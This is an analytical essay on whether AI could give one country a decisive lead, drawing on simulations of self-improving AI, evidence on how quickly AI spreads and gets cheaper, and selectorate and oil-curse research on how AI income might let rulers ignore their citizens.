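Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, which Sytsma treats as self-improving AI. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel drove two. The flywheel is rarely the cause because the leader usually runs short of hardware as its use of AI grows, and its lead then depends on how fast it can build more.

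According to the newsletter summary, runs with self-improving AI also reached a hundredfold gap sooner, with a median of about 10 years compared with 14.5 years for runs without it. Some runs with self-improving AI took only three years.

### How much depends on self-improving AI

The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the one for λx, so it is not the probability that such a gap will occur. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it should have been positive in 62.5% of runs, or about 2,500. With his other ranges, a positive λx always makes the lead grow.

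Nearly 80% of runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the roughly 1,500 other runs. More than half of those other runs converged. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks λx has only a 20% chance of being positive should expect a hundredfold gap in about 20% of cases, well below the 39% to 62% in the table.

Sytsma tested some of his other choices. Lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to a fiftyfold gap added about one percentage point to the share, and changing the constants in his imaginary cases by 20% almost never changed the outcome. These checks suggest that the results depend little on the threshold or the constants, but they don't test whether self-improvement is as likely as the range implies.

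Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on research by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They estimate that AI software has recently improved as fast as if computing power had doubled every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. They think automated research could make this three to six times faster. Sytsma used a speed-up of four times and assumed that half of software progress matters for his measure of technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. Multiplying 0.25, 0.5, 3 and 1.4 gives 0.53, which he rounded down.

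The one-half figure has some support from studies of how much AI progress comes from better algorithms, but the one-quarter figure is a guess about the point in dispute. The result also doesn't quite fit λx, because it is a fixed amount by which the leader pulls ahead each year, while λx is proportional to the lead it already has. The two match only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as productive as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the model makes the leader pull away faster than the calculation justifies.

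*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on self-improvement. It discusses r, a quantity that compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all AI research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Existing estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

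An r above 1 would also help a leader widen its lead, because the country with better AI would improve it faster. λx would then be positive unless copying was strong enough to cancel this effect. But Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited, and that experiments may need more and more computing power as models grow, which could prevent an explosion. They judge that productivity gains from automated research had not reached the necessary threshold by September 2026, though newer systems were probably getting close.

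So a positive λx is a serious possibility, but nobody has measured it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research and are unsure what data they would need to measure the feedback. Sytsma's main advice is that governments should watch the strength of these feedback loops as well as the abilities of the latest models, which is hard to do without such measurements.

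Even a good measurement of self-improvement would not give λx, because λx also includes copying. Gan (2026) models the two separately in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as its AI gets better, and through copying, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. In his example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from copying and would take a year to catch a leader that stopped. These numbers describe an invented scenario, but the separation is useful because, in Sytsma's model, a leader with rapidly self-improving AI and poor security could have the same λx as one with slow progress and well-kept secrets. Stopping leaks would help the first leader far more.

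### Gradual progress and secret ideas

Sytsma also cites an older argument that a lead could become decisive without a sudden leap. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that a great power 30 years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have taken over the world. At that pace, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage, and leads of that length are common in technology. Britain could not keep its industrial secrets for 30 years, but an AI developer might keep its own for a year or two, because it would have to watch far fewer people than a country guarding its whole economy.

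Kokotajlo later corrected a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused the number of secret ideas a leader has with the time a rival needs to catch up. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every developer keeps all its ideas secret, the number of extra ideas the leader has grows, but its lead in time stays the same.

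In reality, developers share many ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, everyone speeds up together and the lead shrinks when measured in time. Keeping a three-year lead while progress becomes ten times as fast would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. In a comment below the review, Kokotajlo wrote that his core argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, at least when many developers contribute to progress.

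He still believed that a lead of a few months to three years could be decisive if a developer held it, and that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start could probably hold one. He also reported that Paul Christiano, who had doubted Bostrom's account of a single dominant project, found it plausible that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Christiano's doubts were about smaller actors such as companies.

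Sytsma cites the 2019 argument without the correction. His equations avoid the mistake because they measure the lead as a ratio and allow for copying. But the correction is a reason to doubt high values of λx. The more a leader relies on research its rivals can also read, the harder it is for its technology gap to feed its own growth.

### If the follower fights back

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could stop a lead from growing. He reran the simulations that ended in a hundredfold gap, weakening the leader's feedback loops from the moment its income first reached five times the follower's.

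He compared two policies, each in weak, medium and strong versions. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's AI research and limits its hardware, for example by restricting supplies it needs. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. In "ecosystem containment", the follower and its partners use technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of their markets. The medium version cuts β by a tenth and ρ by a fifth, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

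| Follower's policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-improving AI | Average delay if not avoided | Hundredfold gap avoided, no self-improvement | Average delay if not avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
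| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Denial works well against a lead built on hardware but badly against self-improving AI. Sytsma argues that this is because most of the measures act on deployment and hardware, while the lead grows through research. Another reason is that even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so any λx above 0.06 stays positive and the lead keeps growing. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 might produce very different results. One weakness of the results without self-improvement is that they come from only about 80 runs.

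Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early, about twice as many as if it started when the gap was fivefold. It fits the runs without self-improving AI less well, because strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, while switching from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap raised the success rate from 30% to 93%.

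The table also doesn't test American export controls, because Sytsma simulated a follower trying to hold back the leader. If the US is the leader, its controls are meant to hold back the follower. In his equations, a leader's controls would widen the gaps by slowing copying and the growth of the follower's hardware, but he didn't simulate this. His newsletter summary suggests that controls on frontier AI may be necessary but not sufficient, because China can build infrastructure and deploy AI on a large scale without the best models. That is a reasonable inference from the hardware route, but the success rates in the table aren't evidence for it.

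The simulated policies also cost the follower nothing. Sytsma doesn't consider whether a country with a fifth of the leader's income per person could cut off the leader's supplies, or what the leader would do in response.

### Misuse, trade and catch-up

Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. The model therefore doesn't cover whether an authoritarian leader would behave worse than a democratic one. It also leaves out the possibility that a leader might lose its advantage by losing control of its systems.

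In the model, the two blocs do not trade goods, and there are no other countries to form alliances or sell to both sides. Markets are competitive, so no company charges monopoly prices for AI. Leaving out monopoly pricing could skew the results in either direction, because monopoly profits might pay for more hardware, while high prices might slow the spread of AI through the leader's own economy.

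The constants also stay the same for 20 years. Sytsma acknowledges that a wider gap might make copying more attractive, so that the rate of catch-up would rise with the gap. In that case, a lead that grows forever in his model would instead level off, though perhaps at a very large size.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the US and China under different assumptions, which can favour the follower. In its simulations, the US keeps a steady lead while AI mainly helps human workers. Once AI can produce on its own, growth depends more on the number and capability of a country's AI agents, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the US by increasing both.

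### If AI cannot replace every worker

In Sytsma's main model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. One AI worker may be worth several people, but there is no job that only people can do. An appendix relaxes this assumption by making effective labour per person

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the amount of AI labour per human worker, η is its productivity compared with a person's, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between human and AI labour. Perfect substitution means that σ is infinite. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises effective labour by

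(ηa)^ε / (1 + (ηa)^ε) per cent

Suppose σ is 2. Then 1% more AI labour adds 0.33% to effective labour when AI does a quarter as much work as people, and 0.67% when it does four times as much. Human labour therefore weakens the feedback loops at first, but this effect disappears as AI takes over more of the work. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would change the timing and size of a decisive advantage but would not necessarily prevent it.

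This holds only if σ is above 1. Below 1, human work becomes a bottleneck, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. With σ at 0.3, the value they use for tasks, increasing the AI workforce from the size of the human one to an unlimited size would raise effective labour by only about a third. The leader could then deploy far more AI than the follower and gain very little income from it. It could still get ahead through better technology, but the flywheel and the hardware route would lose most of their effect.

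## How quickly AI and its profits spread to other countries

In Sytsma's model, a follower catches up if it copies and deploys AI fast enough to outweigh the leader's feedback loops. Researchers now measure some of these speeds directly. Their figures are also relevant to a more basic objection to racing for AGI, which is that a country's success may depend on how widely it uses AI, regardless of who builds it first.

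Who can build a frontier model, who can use one, and who keeps the profit are separate questions, though arguments about AI's spread often merge them. Only American and Chinese developers are at or near the frontier, but a hospital in Kenya can rent an American model over the internet or run a Chinese one on rented chips. How much Kenya gains depends on what the hospital does with the model and what it pays. Even if only the leading country can build frontier models, Aschenbrenner's forecast also requires that country to use AI much more than others do, or to collect most of the profit when they use it.

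### Why wide use may matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed case for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which asks why economic leadership has passed from one country to another. The usual answer is that a country gets ahead by being first in a few new industries and collecting the profits. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), an IMF review of the book, gives steel, chemicals, motor vehicles and semiconductors as examples. Ding objects that this theory doesn't explain how innovation in one industry leads to lasting growth across an economy.

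Ding's own theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they can change most industries. They add little to growth until thousands of firms have reorganised their work around them, which takes decades. The country that gains most is the one whose firms do this fastest and most widely, even if the technology was invented elsewhere. Ding thinks this mainly requires a large supply of ordinary engineers and technicians, and that a few brilliant laboratories cannot make up for a shortage of them.

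Britain's industrial revolution is Ding's first historical case. British cotton production surged after the invention of two spinning machines, the spinning jenny and the water frame, and the older theory treats cotton as the source of Britain's lead. But the IMF review notes that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later rise in productivity, industrial production and income per person. Ding attributes Britain's lead to the spread of machinery and the factory system across industry. France had excellent scientists and engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install a machine, repair it and adapt it to another trade. If he is right, the machines that Parliament banned from export mattered less to Britain's advantage than the workers who knew how to use them. Those workers were also much harder for rivals to smuggle out.

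Britain both invented many of the machines and adopted them widely, so this case can't settle the question. Ding's comparison of Germany and the United States before the First World War is a better test. German companies dominated synthetic dyes and much of the rest of the chemical industry, while American companies spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one manufacturing industry to another. The US became the leading economy, but other explanations also fit, such as the shift out of agriculture that Broadberry emphasises or America's huge domestic market. There have been too few great-power transitions to rule these out.

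Applied to AI, the theory implies that a country with slightly worse models could still win by using them more. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, China does this. Ding is less worried, since he has argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

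*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of an AI method from the development of products, their first use, and their spread through the economy. Each step has its own speed limit. A laboratory can improve a model in weeks, but a hospital must test it, train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Something similar happened with electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan puts the timescale for AI's transformative effects at "over decades" and advises governments to promote diffusion.

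Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified part of this. In September 2025, a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argued that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself. But in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still held that no laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a research organisation that will study self-improvement, among other things. They continue to think that people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities will.

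The exception matters because self-improving AI also drives nearly all of the largest gaps in Sytsma's simulations. The normal-technology view is therefore a good argument against expecting today's AI to produce a runaway lead, but a weaker argument against expecting AGI to produce one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a related objection, accepting that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denying that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

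### How far behind the best available models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a country with enough chips and skilled people to run the best one doesn't have to be further behind than roughly the gap between that model and the best proprietary model.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap on 3 December. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on an index of many tests. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

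The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, and the US is about three months behind China in open-weight models. The lag of open-weight models is therefore not the same as China's lag behind the US.

Others have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of them private. Two sources cover cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry.

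| Source | Subject | Lag of the best open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
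| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The private tests are probably the best guide to real work, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but not to questions they have never seen. So the true lag may be closer to nine months than three.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. They may not continue, because developers of open models have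 less left to copy as they get closer.

These figures leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with those models. If companies hold their models back for longer, the real gap could widen while the measured gap stays the same.

### Falling prices

A country can also fall behind because it cannot afford good AI, but so far prices have dropped very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise an Epoch AI study, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score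 for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% per quarter at first and by 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium until competition and better technology remove it. At the initial rate, the price falls to about a third of its original level after three months and about a ninth after six. A seller whose rivals are three to six months behind therefore has little time to profit from any one level of performance.

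A leading developer can still earn a premium by staying ahead. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance, so cheap open-weight models threaten them less than it might seem.

The cost of a test answer is also only part of the cost of using AI. One reader of the Epoch AI summary observed that real work includes failed attempts, checking and human approval, and expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the drop came from companies selling at a loss to win customers. Either problem would make the 13-fold figure a poor forecast of what a foreign business will pay to get a job done.

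### Access and use

Poor countries have often obtained new technologies without using them much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) examined two centuries of data on when technologies reached each country and how intensively people there used them. New technologies have reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but the gap with rich countries in how much people use them has grown. In the paper's model, these two changes account for about 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820.

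In 2025, AI use was higher in richer countries. Anthropic compared each country's share of the use of its model, Claude, with that country's share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's use was more than four times what its working-age population would predict, while India's was about a quarter. Across countries, 1% higher income per person was associated with about 0.7% more use per person. The data cover only Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China, and people in poorer countries may prefer free or open-weight models. Still, the data suggest that access to the same model over the internet won't by itself produce equal use.

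Cerutti and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap*, an IMF working paper. They model countries that differ in how much of their economy AI can affect, how ready they are to adopt it, and how easily they can get the technology and data. They estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better access and preparation shrink the difference but are unlikely to remove it. The model covers AI that people have to fit into existing industries, so it provides little evidence about robots that could build an industry from nothing.

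Even in rich countries, use is still spreading. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. But Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the whole transformation could take a century. He argues that the industrial revolution gave people new physical goods, while most people now get slightly better web searches and amusing pictures from AI. Lambert is describing consumers, so his essay is weak evidence about research or software, where AI could change an economy long before most people noticed.

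If adoption takes 30 years, a three-month lag in models hardly matters, because it is less than 1% of the time firms need to adapt. But if AI could shorten adoption to one year, the same lag would be a quarter of that time.

### A country that buys its AI abroad

Suppose that a country with a GDP of $100 billion builds no AI of its own. Its companies could hand up to 100 million tasks a year to foreign AI. The most valuable task is worth $100 to the buyer, the least valuable is worth almost nothing, and the values fall evenly in between. At a price of p dollars, companies buy 100 − p million tasks. Each one costs the seller $10, mostly for computing. In millions of dollars a year,

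Buyers' gain = (100 − p)² / 2

Sellers' profit = (p − 10)(100 − p)

Competition pushes the price of each task down to its cost of $10. A single seller would earn the most by charging $55. But if companies can use an older open-weight model that does the same tasks for $30 each, including computing and extra checking, the single seller has to charge slightly less than $30. At the other extreme, a single seller that knew its customers well enough could charge each of them the full value of every task.

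| Market | Price | Tasks bought | Buyers' gain | Foreign sellers' profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many competing sellers | $10 | 90 million | $4.05 billion | 0 |
| One seller, with an open-weight fallback | About $30 | 70 million | $2.45 billion | $1.40 billion |
| One seller, no fallback | $55 | 45 million | $1.01 billion | $2.03 billion |
| One seller that charges full value | $10 to $100 | 90 million | 0 | $4.05 billion |

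The technology is the same in every row, but the buyers' gain ranges from 4% of GDP to nothing. An open-weight model can help buyers even if nobody uses it, because it limits what the seller can charge.

The example assumes that people whose work AI takes over find equally productive jobs. If none of them find other work, and the value of each task is only the wage the employer saves, the country as a whole loses even when sellers compete. Its companies save $4.95 billion in wages and pay $0.9 billion to foreign sellers, but its workers lose $4.95 billion, so the country ends up $0.9 billion poorer.

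Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. AI in 2026 looks most like the second row of the table, except that several companies compete at the top. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much.

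Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open-weight models to take a growing share of repetitive automated work. But the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, as an earlier Interconnects review noted, and many customers still pay for the most intelligent model available. Buyers have no fallback for the newest tasks, so profits on those tasks could stay high even as older abilities become almost free. If only one company had AGI, buyers would be in the third or fourth row of the table until another company caught up.

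If many developers sell similar AI models but chips are scarce, chipmakers can raise their prices and collect much of the profit that competition might otherwise pass on to customers.

### Why AGI might spread differently

Electricity companies had nothing to gain by keeping electricity to themselves, but an AI developer might gain by withholding its best model and using it internally. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 for safety reasons when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that about five months later the Chinese company Z.ai had released an open-weight model that also had strong cyberattack abilities.

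This episode supports both sides. Withholding the model gave its chosen users a head start, but didn't stop another country's developer from getting close within half a year. The two models may not have been equal. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found the previous version, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. A five-month lead would matter little for most technologies, but it could be decisive for one that doubled output every few months.

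Unlike electricity, AI can also speed up research on itself. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared, so at least one leading developer is using its own systems heavily. Interconnects suggests that closed laboratories may have another advantage, the ability to train models directly on feedback from their users. This resembles Sytsma's development flywheel, and a developer with few customers would find it hard to copy. Neither point shows that the leaders are now increasing their lead, and the lags of open-weight models are not clearly growing.

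More radically, AGI could remove the shortage of skilled people on which Ding's theory depends. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that companies must do a lot of work to fit today's models into their business, but could take on a future system much as they hire a remote employee. Such a system could redesign a factory and train the staff itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many of the delays come from law, safety testing and the need for trust, which more intelligence doesn't remove.

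If Aschenbrenner is right, it isn't clear which country would benefit. The country that built AGI could automate its own economy sooner. But a country with few engineers could rent as many AI engineers as it needed, so AGI might help it catch up faster than any earlier technology did. That would depend on whether the builder would sell access and whether competition kept the price down.

### Signs that the gaps are widening

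Measuring a lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability. On Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If task length doubled every two months instead of every 5.5, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long. Evaluators should report both the lag and the difference in what models can do, preferably on private tests. They would also need to know when developers first reached each level internally. A longer wait between internal use and public release would be an early sign that companies were keeping AI's benefits for themselves.

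For countries that only buy AI, the most useful figure may be how long a seller can charge a premium for a new ability. If prices stayed high for a year, instead of falling by two thirds in the first quarter as they do now, competition would be weakening. Another sign would be a growing share of national income going to foreign AI companies. But that share could also grow because a country was using more AI and gaining from it, so statisticians would have to compare it with local productivity.

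Surveys that ask whether a business has ever used AI will miss most of a widening gap in how much businesses use it. A firm that summarises a few emails and one that runs 10,000 AI agents would both answer yes. Measuring the amount of AI work per human worker, by country and industry, would capture the difference. If that ratio grew much faster in the US or China than elsewhere, and productivity in the same industries then rose faster there too, it would be strong evidence that access to similar models was no longer enough to keep other countries from falling far behind.

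## Why income from AI could free rulers from their citizens

An authoritarian government that led in AI might need its own people less. Most rulers depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives citizens bargaining power. If AI did the work and the fighting, and its profits paid for the state, a ruler could refuse citizens' demands with little risk, and so would have a motive to misuse AI as well as the means.

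### Why rulers bargain

Rulers have often made concessions to people they needed. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) notes that nineteenth- and twentieth-century European elites shared wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered their lives and stopped their factories. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give a military example in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and as it came into use, power spread to more people and economic inequality fell.

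Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in 2003, gives a general account of such bargains. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A directly elected president needs about half of the voters, while the head of a military junta may need only a few officers. Rulers can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. Private goods are the cheaper way to keep a small coalition loyal, but public goods become cheaper as the coalition grows.

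A simplified calculation shows why rulers prefer small coalitions. Suppose the state has revenue R, the selectorate has S members and the coalition has W. A challenger asks a coalition member to switch sides and promises to divide the revenue among a new coalition, so each member would get R/W. But the challenger may later replace the defector with someone else, and the defector's chance of keeping a place is only W/S. The offer is therefore worth

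(R / W) × (W / S) = R / S

The ruler has to pay each of the W members at least this much, and keeps the rest:

R × (1 − W / S)

With a revenue of 100, a selectorate of one million and a coalition of 1,000, the ruler keeps 99.9, compared with 50 if the coalition is half of the selectorate. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of small coalitions often have power of their own, based on rank or expertise, and would not lose everything if the ruler fell. In that case they could demand more than the formula implies.

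In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add to the theory the threat of revolt by people outside the coalition. A ruler can provide more public goods, which makes people less eager to rebel, or restrict "coordination goods" such as a free press and freedom of assembly, which makes a revolt harder to organise. But people also need to communicate and organise to do business, so these restrictions make the economy less productive. A ruler who lives on taxes bears much of that loss, while one who lives on oil or foreign aid bears little of it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call such income "free resources" because it requires little work from citizens.

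Each response tends to lead to more of the same. Public goods help people organise and win further concessions, and a ruler who has to please both a small coalition and the public may eventually find it easier to widen the coalition. A ruler who represses has to compensate supporters with private rewards, so those supporters have more to lose and become more willing to accept a smaller coalition. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, revolutionary threats made non-democratic leaders more likely to fall, and leaders with free resources were best able to survive them.

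### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler has a budget of 100, which includes income from AI and the value of citizens' taxes, work and military service. Citizens demand a free press and fair courts, and giving in would cost the ruler 25. If the ruler represses them instead, they withhold half their contribution by striking, hiding income or leaving the country.

| Citizens supply | AI supplies | Loss from repression | Cost of concessions | Cheaper choice |
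| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 25 | Concede |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | Either |
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 25 | Repress |

The ruler's character is the same in every row. Repression is cheaper whenever

w × C < K

where C is what citizens contribute, w is the share they withhold under repression, and K is the cost of concessions. With these numbers, the ruler represses if citizens supply less than 50.

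In this formula, the ruler's choice depends on the amount citizens supply, so a windfall doesn't change it if their contribution stays the same. Suppose AI adds 920 to the budget and citizens still supply 80. Repression still costs 40 and concessions still cost 25, so the ruler concedes.

But a windfall also makes power more valuable, and concessions such as a free press increase the risk of losing it. Suppose conceding carries a 2% chance that the ruler loses office and gets nothing. With a budget of 100, conceding leaves 75, worth 73.5 after allowing for the risk, while repressing leaves 60, so the ruler does better by conceding. With a budget of 1,000, conceding leaves 975, worth 955.5 after allowing for the risk, while repressing leaves 960, so the ruler does better by repressing, even though citizens contribute as much as before.

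AI could therefore change a ruler's choice by replacing what citizens supply or by making holding office more valuable, which is mainly how oil changes it.

### What oil has done to politics

Oil is the best available test of what happens when governments get rich without their citizens' work. Specialists on the Middle East had long argued that oil money kept the region's rulers in power, but nearly all of its governments were authoritarian, so there was little to compare. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. In outline, he estimated

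Democracy = a + b₁ × Oil + b₂ × Minerals + b₃ × log(Income) + other factors

Democracy is a score from 0 to 10. Oil is a country's fuel exports and Minerals is its exports of other minerals, both as a percentage of GDP five years earlier. The other factors include the country's earlier democracy score, the Muslim share of its population, and whether it belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

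Ross estimated b₁ at about −0.035, so each additional percentage point of oil exports was associated with a score 0.035 points lower five years later. For a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s, that adds up to a score about 1.5 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and produces little rent.

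The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score falls by 0.93 if income was $800 per person before the discovery, but by only 0.16 if income was $8,000, partly because the same amount of oil is a smaller share of a richer economy.

Ross considered three explanations for the link between oil and authoritarian rule. Governments with oil can keep taxes low, buy support and prevent independent groups from forming. They can also spend more on soldiers and police. Growth based on oil may not produce the educated, specialised workforce that is able to organise and bargain. His data gave each explanation some support, but none accounted for much of the effect. The estimated effect of oil fell by 17% when he included taxes in the equation, by 7% when he included government spending and by 6% when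 he included military spending. The effect of taxes also disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead. Ross cites John Waterbury, a scholar of the Middle East, who found little evidence that taxation had ever led people there to demand accountable government. The link between oil and authoritarian rule is therefore better established than the idea that untaxed citizens stop making demands.

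However, Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. This comparison accounts for differences between countries that no data set records, such as their culture and history.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred their 2011 criticism on this. They assembled data going back to 1800, compared each country with its own past, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They concluded that only eight of 53 states that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically.

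Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s but wrong about the period since. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other states. After 1980, other states did so at more than twice the producers' rate. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers. They also pointed out that most of the 53 states had become more democratic while the rest of the world was doing so faster.

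Their explanation is that governments did not receive most of the money until the 1970s. Before then, a handful of foreign companies controlled the oil industry outside the West and kept most of the rents. Governments then nationalised the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Lall reanalysed the data using estimates for missing values and also found that oil hindered democracy only after this change.

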